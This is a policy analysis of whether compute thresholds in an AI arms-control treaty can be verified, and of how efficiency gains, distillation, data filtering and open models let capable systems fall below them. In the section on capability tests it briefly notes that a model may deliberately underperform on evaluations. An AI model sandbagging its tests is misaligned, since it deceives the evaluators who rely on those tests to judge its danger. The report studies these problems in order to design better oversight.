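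States also have secrets other than weapons knowledge to protect. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers recovered a model's design from physical signals such as a chip's magnetic emissions. A sensor that can distinguish training from ordinary use, even a power meter, might therefore also help a competitor copy the model.

Activity records could be sensitive even if they revealed nothing about a model's design. If an army used a data centre to analyse intelligence, a rival that saw a sudden increase in activity might suspect an operation was coming. Each side would also learn from the registry where the other's most valuable computing sites are, which would be useful in a war.

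Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security, and consider it the central political problem for some agreements. Their main remedy combines hashes with a jointly guarded neutral data centre like the one the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests. The developer's own data centre would produce hashes of its code, weights and data, using either confidential computing or devices on the network. The developer would then submit the real data to the neutral centre, which would check them against the hashes and release only the result.

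The equipment could contain a backdoor, and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore see advantages in using simpler devices outside the AI chips, because the parties could build these devices together or test them more easily. Cankaya and colleagues' design goes further by using passive optical splitters that let the developer see everything the device sends to the inspectors, so the two sides do not have to trust the same processor.

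Harack and colleagues advise building AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it. For military AI, they suggest research into data centres in containers that inspectors could verify and monitor, and that the owner could move to an undisclosed place. But the registry would then be unable to show where some of the most important chips were. Parties could also delay the checks until information about the activity was less sensitive, though a violation would then go undetected for longer.

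Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train efficiently across many small sites and that the treaty covers military uses. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because physical access can often replace missing technology. These views are compatible, because states willing to open their data centres could verify a good deal now, while others would have to wait for technology that reveals less to inspectors.

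### Why a capability test is harder to verify

Scher and Thiergart give three conditions for verifying a capability test. The evaluators must have the right model, both sides must keep their secrets, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure.

To meet the first condition, inspectors could compare a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the weights at the end of training. They might re-run part of the training to confirm where the weights came from. A capability test could therefore require the same check as a declaration of compute, plus the test itself.

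Scher and Thiergart considered the second condition nearly solved in theory for basic tests. In practice, when they wrote, confidential computing on H100s worked with only one chip at a time, too few for a frontier model.

The third condition is the hardest, because a model may underperform and hidden questions may be unfair. A serious evaluator may also need to fine-tune the model or look inside it, which requires much more access than asking it questions. Harack and colleagues suggest testing whether a hidden evaluation does what its owner claims, but they acknowledge that such tests may never be perfect.

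Counting operations avoids the question of fairness, since neither party can change the result by choosing different questions.

Compute has less of an advantage over capability tests if the parties want strict verification by re-running training. That requires a facility that can hold one country's weights and code without leaking them to the other, and the same facility can also run secret capability tests. The parties would still disagree about whether the test questions were fair, but some of the technical reasons for preferring compute would be gone. The secrecy argument for compute is therefore strongest for a treaty that relies on registries and inspections, even though these give a much less exact count of training compute.

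### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Each side checked compliance from a distance by estimating the other's yields from seismic waves, so neither had to reveal how its weapons worked.

Seismologists used a formula of this form:

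magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The value of a depends on the rock around and beneath the test site. The rock beneath Nevada weakened the waves more than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a small difference in magnitude means a large difference in estimated yield. If b is 0.8, an error of 0.4 in magnitude can roughly triple the estimated yield, making a legal test of 100 kilotons look like an illegal one of more than 300.

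In the 1980s, American officials said that some Soviet tests had probably violated the treaty. Many seismologists replied that the US government's calibration exaggerated Soviet yields. Under the treaty, the two countries were to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have helped settle the dispute, but only after ratification. The United States had not ratified the treaty, partly because of doubts about verification.

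In 1988 the two governments conducted a Joint Verification Experiment. Each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site and let the other's scientists measure the yield from close by, while seismic stations recorded the explosion from far away. The scientists could then compare the two measurements. In 1990 the governments agreed on a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after they signed it.

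Compute measurements need calibration too, since utilisation and energy per operation vary between chips and workloads, much as rock varies between test sites. The United States and China could hold a similar experiment. They could train a model together on public data, record the power and network traffic, and each estimate the compute without seeing the chip records. Then they could re-run parts of the training to measure how much results differ when neither side cheats. They would have to protect the measuring equipment, but the model would contain no secrets. Holding the experiment before the treaty took effect would let them agree on margins of error before either had accused the other of cheating.

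It would do less to help them find undeclared runs. Seismic waves from a large underground explosion cross borders whether or not the government cooperates, so in the 1980s both sides generally knew when a test had occurred and argued about its size. A training run in a small hidden facility produces no comparable signal.

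## Estimating how fast efficiency gains weaken the threshold

A compute threshold covers a smaller share of dangerous models each year, even if inspectors verify compliance perfectly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. A dangerous capability that takes more compute than the threshold today may take less in a few years. Published estimates of this yearly efficiency gain range from about threefold to 60-fold. The threshold could stay useful for several years at the low end of that range, but for only a few months at the high end.

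### What scaling laws establish

To find a scaling law, researchers train a series of models of different sizes in the same way. They then measure each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

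N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to their experiments.

If α and β were both 0.3, a developer who used ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens would halve both errors, because 10 to the power of 0.3 is about 2. That would take 100 times as much compute. Because the errors shrink predictably with scale, companies use small training runs to forecast the results of a large one.

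The constants apply to one method and one kind of data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.093. Hoffmann's team had found 0.154, using different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. Ten times the compute removes about 19% of the removable loss at the lower exponent and about 30% at the higher one.

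Researchers can also find a better way to divide the same compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to train larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Ho and colleagues calculate that this correction alone cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of frontier models.

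Abilities also do not always improve steadily as loss falls. Heim and Koessler point out that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and that some abilities seem to appear suddenly even though loss falls smoothly.

### The yearly efficiency factor

Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If the capability takes C FLOP today, then after n years:

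compute needed = C / gⁿ

The same relationship gives effective compute. A run of T FLOP in n years' time will perform like a run of T × gⁿ with today's methods. Rearranging the formula gives the time until a capability that now takes C falls below a threshold T:

n = log(C/T) / log(g)

The sample clause, with its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, covers Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 after training it with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At g = 3, a developer could match Llama with less than 10²⁵ FLOP about 15 months later. The clause would then cover the old model but not an equally capable new one.

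### How researchers have estimated g

The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who gathered results on three standard collections of text for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They adapted Hoffmann's formula so that each parameter and each token counted for more in later years, and fitted the rate of increase to the data. To choose among about 90 versions of the formula, they left out one model at a time and checked how well each version predicted that model's result.

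In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Most writers round g to 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal survey of such estimates, gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 after an update to the data.

The figure describes only past progress in pre-training. It implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large between any two models in their data. Larger models also tended to use newer methods, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement came from size and how much from methods. The formula also assumes that every developer is equally skilled at any given date. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's objection that this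 assumption could push the estimate well above or well below the true rate.

To include recent models, researchers need a yardstick that lasts longer than a single benchmark, since models now reach the top of most benchmarks within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then related capability to training compute:

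capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because within each family the training recipe stayed the same while the size changed. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a g of about 6.

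Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a g of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20. With statistical error included, estimates of g from the three families range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The team distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

On their scale, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if nobody could use more compute, compared with the 0.55 units a year at which the frontier has been moving. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart, so an equal gain at a fixed level of compute would take roughly three and a half years. The team's range for the yearly rise is 0.1 to 0.5 units, which means the gain could take anywhere from two to ten years. A ban on larger training runs would therefore slow progress considerably but not stop it.

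MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the main estimates, a g of 16 to 60. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. The estimate comes from fitting a line over time through the models that reached a given capability with the least compute, and measuring how steeply the line falls. Epoch AI attributes the estimate to Scher and records his overall guess as 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

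Lines like these are fitted to only a few models, so one pair can change the slope a lot. Epoch AI mentions a capability level at which the method gives a 30,000-fold efficiency gain per year. It also notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that month were treated as typical, g would be 5¹², or about 240 million.

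Epoch AI's own guess is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The survey's author contributed to some of the studies it covers, so this is informed judgement rather than independent confirmation.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly in which capability they hold fixed. MIRI's estimate is for catch-up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a level another has already reached. Latecomers can copy published methods, use better public data and sometimes train on a larger model's answers. Developers extending the frontier have less to copy, so the compute needed should fall faster for catch-up.

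The main concern for a weapons treaty is catch-up. If a large model turns out to help with pathogens, the parties will want to know when a model below the threshold could do the same. This is a reason to take the estimate of 16 seriously, even though the evidence for it is thin and the estimate of 3 is based on far more models.

Similar figures can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement between three estimates, all between 3× and 4× a year, is a coincidence. Only two of them matter for a threshold on training compute, because they concern the compute needed for training, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

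Ho and colleagues' 2024 study cannot separate better algorithms from better data, and some researchers, including Beren Millidge in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), think data produced most of the efficiency gains. According to Epoch AI's summary, Millidge argues that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and that they spend enormous sums on it. Millidge does see algorithms contributing more recently, through reinforcement learning and changes to model design.

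In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea on small models. They varied the model recipe from GPT-2's in 2019 to the much newer OLMo-2's, and the data from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to the far larger and better-filtered collections of 2025. Taken at face value, their results suggest that most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data, but they warn against reading them that way. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison that points the other way, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

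The answer matters for a treaty because data is easy to copy and share. One well-filtered public dataset can lower the compute that every developer needs, and a treaty that restricted only research on algorithms would not cover it. Data may also improve some abilities more than others. Text chosen to improve a model's mathematics, for example, might help its virology much less than a small collection of laboratory protocols would. All the estimates above are based on text prediction or general benchmarks, so g for help with weapons could be higher or lower than any of them.

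The 2024 study leaves out post-training, and the later ones account for it only partly, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they spend on it. Post-training can bring large one-off gains. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models' gains on some science and mathematics benchmarks were equivalent to those from a tenfold increase in compute. A yearly average doesn't show such sudden gains, and a threshold set just before one could be out of date almost immediately.

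Most estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models, the largest with 29 million parameters. They changed one feature at a time and measured how much more or less compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Combined, the improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, which is also far below 22,000.

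They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew with size, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one that took more compute to reach. If the trend holds up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 budgets, the transformer would be 352 times more efficient. Including the better balance of data and parameters and the smaller improvements brings the total gain since 2012 to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

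On this account, much of what looks like steady invention came from a few old ideas whose benefits grew with training compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of ever larger mixture-of-experts models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers because the advantage over them is always twofold.

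If that is right, a fixed threshold should weaken more slowly than the historical figures suggest. Developers who stay below it would miss the efficiency gains that come from scaling up, and would need new ideas. A ban on larger runs might also make those ideas harder to find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small experiments by a University of Chicago group, who found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. A treaty that only required notification would not make new ideas harder to find, since companies could keep experimenting at any scale.

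But Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate their LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and they did not run experiments on data or post-training. There is also evidence of progress at constant scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the company's 2020 model, GPT-3, but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this pair that g was between 2 and 5. Growth in compute cannot explain the difference, so a drafter should not expect g to fall close to 1 just because the threshold is fixed.

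### What this does to a threshold

The table applies the formula to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| g | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold | What a run just under 10²⁵ FLOP matches after three years, in FLOP with today's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 3.1 years | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 | 1 year | 10²⁸ |
| 16 | 0.83 years | 4.1 × 10²⁸ |
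| 60 | 0.56 years | 2.2 × 10³⁰ |

At g = 3, a model trained three years from now with compute just under the limit would be as capable as one trained today with well over 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. At g = 6, it would be as capable as one trained today with more than 10²⁷ operations, the highest threshold among the proposed bans.

These figures assume that g stays the same for three years, which is hard to believe at the top of the range. If g were 60 throughout, a single H100 running at 40% utilisation could, after three years, reproduce the capability of a 10²⁵ FLOP model in about 32 hours. Ho and colleagues (2024) say their results are not compelling evidence that applying every modern improvement at once can shrink models so drastically. An estimate of 60 may describe rapid catching up after a breakthrough, but it is a poor guide to efficiency gains over the life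 of a treaty.

The rate could also rise. Ho, Denain and their co-authors found that frontier progress, as measured by their capability scores, nearly doubled in speed from April 2024. They treat this result cautiously because the same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, and because growth in compute also contributes to the speed. Still, a drafter who relies on data that end in 2023 would miss such a change.

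For planning, a g of 3 per year seems reasonable as a slow case and 6 to 10 as a middle one, with 16 as a warning of how fast catch-up may be. Even in the slow case, the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years, so uncertainty about g does not justify ignoring it.

Efficiency gains would weaken the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft even before the agreement took effect. After two years at g = 3, a run at that limit would match a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run using 2025 methods. At g = 6, it would match a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost as much compute as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The draft's restrictions on research could not slow these early gains.

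### Whether the threshold becomes obsolete

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it might soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that she identifies real challenges but think she misjudges what thresholds are for. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually as techniques improve, and they describe the threshold as an initial filter that regulators will update and follow with closer tests.

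Whether the change is gradual depends on how quickly the threshold can be amended. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold by issuing a delegated act, though Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. Two rival governments would have to agree on a new number, and perhaps ratify it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to enter into force. At g = 6, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 36-fold during a two-year dispute. Hooker's word "obsolete" is the better description for a treaty that is slow to amend, even if Heim and Koessler are right that nothing happens suddenly.

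Efficiency gains allow dangerous models to be trained with less compute than the threshold, so a filter based on compute misses them. Closer testing does not fix this, because it only clears harmless models that the filter has already caught. The EU can correct the mistake by designating a small model individually, but parties that cannot share tests have no equivalent.

Heim and Koessler's discussion of where to set a threshold contains a better defence of a fixed one. They consider models larger than any yet trained the most important to cover, because these may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. A fixed threshold will continue to cover such models as long as the biggest developers keep increasing the compute they use. It will miss only smaller models with abilities that larger models had earlier, and they note that society may have adapted to some of those abilities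 by then.

Adaptation is plausible for some dangers, such as software flaws, which companies can fix after a new model finds them and before weaker models can. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because vaccines and detection systems take years to build and the instructions for producing a pathogen are still dangerous years later. The argument from adaptation therefore works better for a treaty about unexpected capabilities in the most advanced models than for one about weapons.

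Pilz, Heim and Brown found in 2023 that greater efficiency lets more actors reach capabilities that only the richest developers had before, and also lets the richest developers reach new ones. The largest developers benefit from both better methods and more chips. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study suggests that between 2014 and 2023, the compute behind leading language models grew about a million-fold and efficiency about 22,000-fold, for a combined increase of roughly 22 billion-fold. If efficiency gains also grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the largest developers get the larger share of them.

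Capabilities spread to other actors faster than g alone implies, because chips also become cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at about $7 million. With both trends combined, matching that run three years later would cost just under $100,000 at g = 3 and about $12,000 at g = 6. Far more groups could afford that, and their runs would fall well below the threshold.

Since dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, a compute threshold can still give warning. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can help with a weapon, and the treaty's threshold is 10²⁵. A model trained below the threshold could have the same ability after about 4.2 years at g = 3, 2.6 years at g = 6 and 1.7 years at g = 16. Governments could use that time to tighten controls on laboratory supplies or prepare medical defences. But they would have to know that the large model had the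 ability, which they can learn only from a capability test. If the state that ran the test keeps the result secret, the other side will not know that this period has begun.

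## Finding dangerous models that the threshold misses

A compute threshold misses some dangerous models and covers some harmless ones from the day a treaty takes effect, even before efficiency gains weaken the threshold. The missed models matter more in a weapons treaty. Covering a harmless model wastes its developer's time and money, but a missed model can help someone build a weapon without any duty applying to it.

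OpenAI's o3 may be a dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss. It scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that it beat 94% of them on questions from their own specialities. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) lists o3 among the leading models that used less than three times the training compute of GPT-4. GPT-4 is usually estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so o3 probably used less than 6 × 10²⁵, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

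### Whether compute predicts help with weapons

The most direct evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which compared the estimated training compute of 21 chat models with their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.91 for biology, 0.83 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity.

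These correlations are high, but they come from models of very different sizes. Ren and colleagues' list includes a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion. Similarly, age predicts height very well among children from two to sixteen, but poorly among eleven-year-olds. The disputed cases under a treaty would all be close to the threshold, where a correlation across the whole range is of little use.

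The figures also don't show that compute predicts weapons knowledge in particular. The same scores correlated almost as strongly with the models' general ability (0.88, 0.81 and 0.86), and generally able models are good at multiple-choice tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

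No comparable correlation for the models of 2025 and 2026 seems to have been published, and one would be hard to calculate because leading developers rarely disclose their training compute. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) reports scores on an open-ended version of the chemistry questions of 70% to 75% for o1 and GPT-4o, 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without compute figures, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the differences is due to scale.

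The best recent data on the spread in capability come from MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined how much of the variation in scores among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 came from training compute, release date, developer and the individual model. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among those of major developers. It accounted for 80% to 90% of the best models' performance.

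After allowing for date and developer, they found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. An efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 10²⁵. On a test of difficult mathematics the ratio was 186, possibly because some developers had trained their models specifically for mathematics. The spread might be just as wide in weapons work if a government laboratory trained a model for it.

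A compute threshold can therefore identify the few most capable models fairly well, but it sorts the rest badly. Even if test scores rose perfectly with compute, a high score would not be enough to show that a model is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that a low score on a biorisk benchmark is reassuring, while a high one is ambiguous because it may not translate into real help with making a biological weapon.

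### Post-training and inference compute

Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. Developers had found ways to improve models a lot after pre-training, especially through reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reasoning its way to a correct answer. According to Erben and colleagues, compute is only weakly correlated with a model's average performance over many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. A model's ability to help with a particular weapon is much closer to performance on a single task than to average performance over many.

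Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that could solve 45% of a set of school mathematics problems. Further training on good synthetic data, using about 2% of the original compute, raised this to 68%. Small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across many fields, and Erben and colleagues think a certain amount of pre-training is needed before techniques applied after it can work. This limits how small a broadly capable model can be, but may not limit a model that has to do only one thing.

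Reasoning methods brought a gain worth about ten times the compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training could be matched for $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough and depends on the benchmark. If it is about right, a model that would have needed slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, could be trained with slightly more than 10²⁵, the EU's threshold. Counting post-training compute, as the sample clause does, barely changes this because post-training adds so little.

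Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is better at many useful tasks, including coding. A threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model. GPT-4.5's extra scale may also have brought less than OpenAI hoped. Epoch AI's Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

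Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary because OpenAI had little time and had not yet learned to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Post-training compute was also growing too fast to remain a small part of total training compute for much more than a year. Compute may therefore become a better guide to the capabilities of the largest models again, but developers with less money can still use the same methods on models below the threshold.

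A finished model can also do more if a user lets it work for longer. In one exercise, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lets a model process up to 100 million tokens while it attempts a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and records how far it gets as it uses them. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, 100 million tokens take about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of 10²⁵. The treaty's count stops at the end of training, so it would include none of these operations. Extra tokens do not always help, though. One model in AISI's exercise kept pace with a stronger one up to step 11 and then stalled.

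### Distillation

A small model trained on a large model's answers can acquire abilities that would otherwise take it far more training to learn, because the large model's developer has already used the compute needed to discover them.

Mertens and colleagues list the use of teacher models as one possible reason some companies get more from their compute. They estimate that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers and Microsoft about 60 times as efficient. Part of Microsoft's advantage may come from training its small Phi models on large amounts of text written by bigger models. Such text can also resemble test questions, so the scores may overstate the models' abilities.

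Distillation is too common to treat as a sign of cheating. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes combining two teachers, one trained for capability and the other for safety, into a single model.

Distillation does not pass on every capability equally well. AISI and the US government's testing centre jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This could be because a student model learns mainly what its teacher was asked to demonstrate, and commercial models refuse many requests about attacks. If so, these refusals would offer some protection against weapons knowledge spreading by accident, but none against a government distilling its own unrestricted model into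 a smaller one.

### Narrow biological models

Most of the evidence about compute concerns chatbots. Biologists also use models trained on DNA or protein sequences, and some of these could let an expert do something new, whereas a chatbot might help a beginner with known methods. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that compute strongly predicts the capabilities of chatbots, but that it is an open question how well it predicts those of biological tools.

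Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners trained on DNA, is one of the largest. The bigger version has about 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them one letter of a DNA sequence. The usual formula gives:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate of Evo 2's training compute is approximate because the model is not an ordinary transformer. The estimate is between a fifth and a quarter of the EU's threshold and about a forty-fifth of California's. MIRI's draft would have banned the training run. The AI Act would probably not classify Evo 2 as posing systemic risk even if its training compute were five times larger, since the Act's threshold applies only to general-purpose models.

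The limit of 10²³ FLOP for biological models in President Biden's revoked order would easily have covered the larger version. The smaller version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which works out to almost exactly 10²³ FLOP.

Evo 2 is better evidence of a gap in the rules than of a present danger. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such filtering works. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of the research by Princeton's CITP, says that hazardous knowledge can persist in a filtered model and be recovered. But Scale AI, which took part in the research, describes Evo 2's predictions on the risky tasks as "too modest and unreliable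 to be easily weaponized today". On one such task, they had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows misuse but does not prevent it, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further on public data. Such training has historically required time and skill, but coding agents may lower both requirements.

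### Training data

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can contain very different knowledge about weapons. O'Brien and colleagues demonstrated this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on data from which they had removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological threats.

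In the full version of their filter, a program finds documents containing at least two terms from a list, and a small classifier decides which of those to remove. The filter used less than 1% as much compute as training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the program found, about 8% of the total.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats. When they had to rate each answer separately, they did no better than chance. On unrelated tests they did as well as the ordinary model. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them further on about 300 million tokens. A compute threshold cannot distinguish the filtered models from the ordinary one, so it would cover all of them or none.

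Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, express the effect of filtering training data as an equivalent reduction in training compute. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole medical documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed just the medical words and passages, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. The effect grew with scale over the range they tested, but nobody knows whether it keeps growing up to a treaty's threshold.

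It is less clear how long the ignorance lasts. *DETER* (2026), which also used medicine as the stand-in and models of up to about a billion parameters, found that a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after further training on 100,000 tokens of medical articles. O'Brien and colleagues' models had resisted further training on 3,000 times as much text. The conflict may be partly due to the studies' different measures, because a model can quickly get better at predicting the wording of medical articles without learning enough medicine to answer questions.

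Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers, the models did well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering very large datasets is expensive and prone to error, partly because the text is in many languages and whether a document is harmful depends on its context.

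These experiments removed knowledge, but a developer can also concentrate it. A weapons laboratory with its own records could put far more relevant material into a small model than a chatbot company would find on the web. Good data helps most when compute is limited. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies the removal of low-quality text rather than hazardous text, projects that its filters would remain useful until training budgets reach as much as about 10³⁰ FLOP. Every model near a proposed threshold uses far less compute than that.

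### How quickly open models follow

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, puts the lag for open models in general at four to eight months.

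AISI's comparison covers only cyber abilities, and AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. The wide gap it later found for Kimi K3 supports this warning, even though Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so their scores may slightly understate their abilities.

AISI compares release dates, not training compute, so its results do not show which of these models a given threshold would cover. But a treaty that set its threshold just under the compute of the best current model would probably miss models that soon match it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer six months behind could match that model with about 58% of its compute. If it falls sixteenfold, the developer would need only 25%. Both amounts are below the threshold.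 A threshold ten times lower would cover an average follower, but because efficiency varies 41-fold, some followers would still fall below it.

When a closed model is misused, its developer can block the user or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can do neither, and users can remove the safeguards. Open models are also cheap to run. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on what AISI paid or estimated. A treaty that covered only the frontier would give defenders a few months in which the strongest cyber abilities were under some control.

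### Adding separate rules

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that a treaty could have a separate rule for each gap. President Biden's order, for example, set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But checking compliance with such rules would be difficult because of what inspectors would need to see.

| Gap | Possible rule | What another state must check |
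|---|---|---|
| Post-training | A low limit on further training of capable models | Many runs too small to find from outside |
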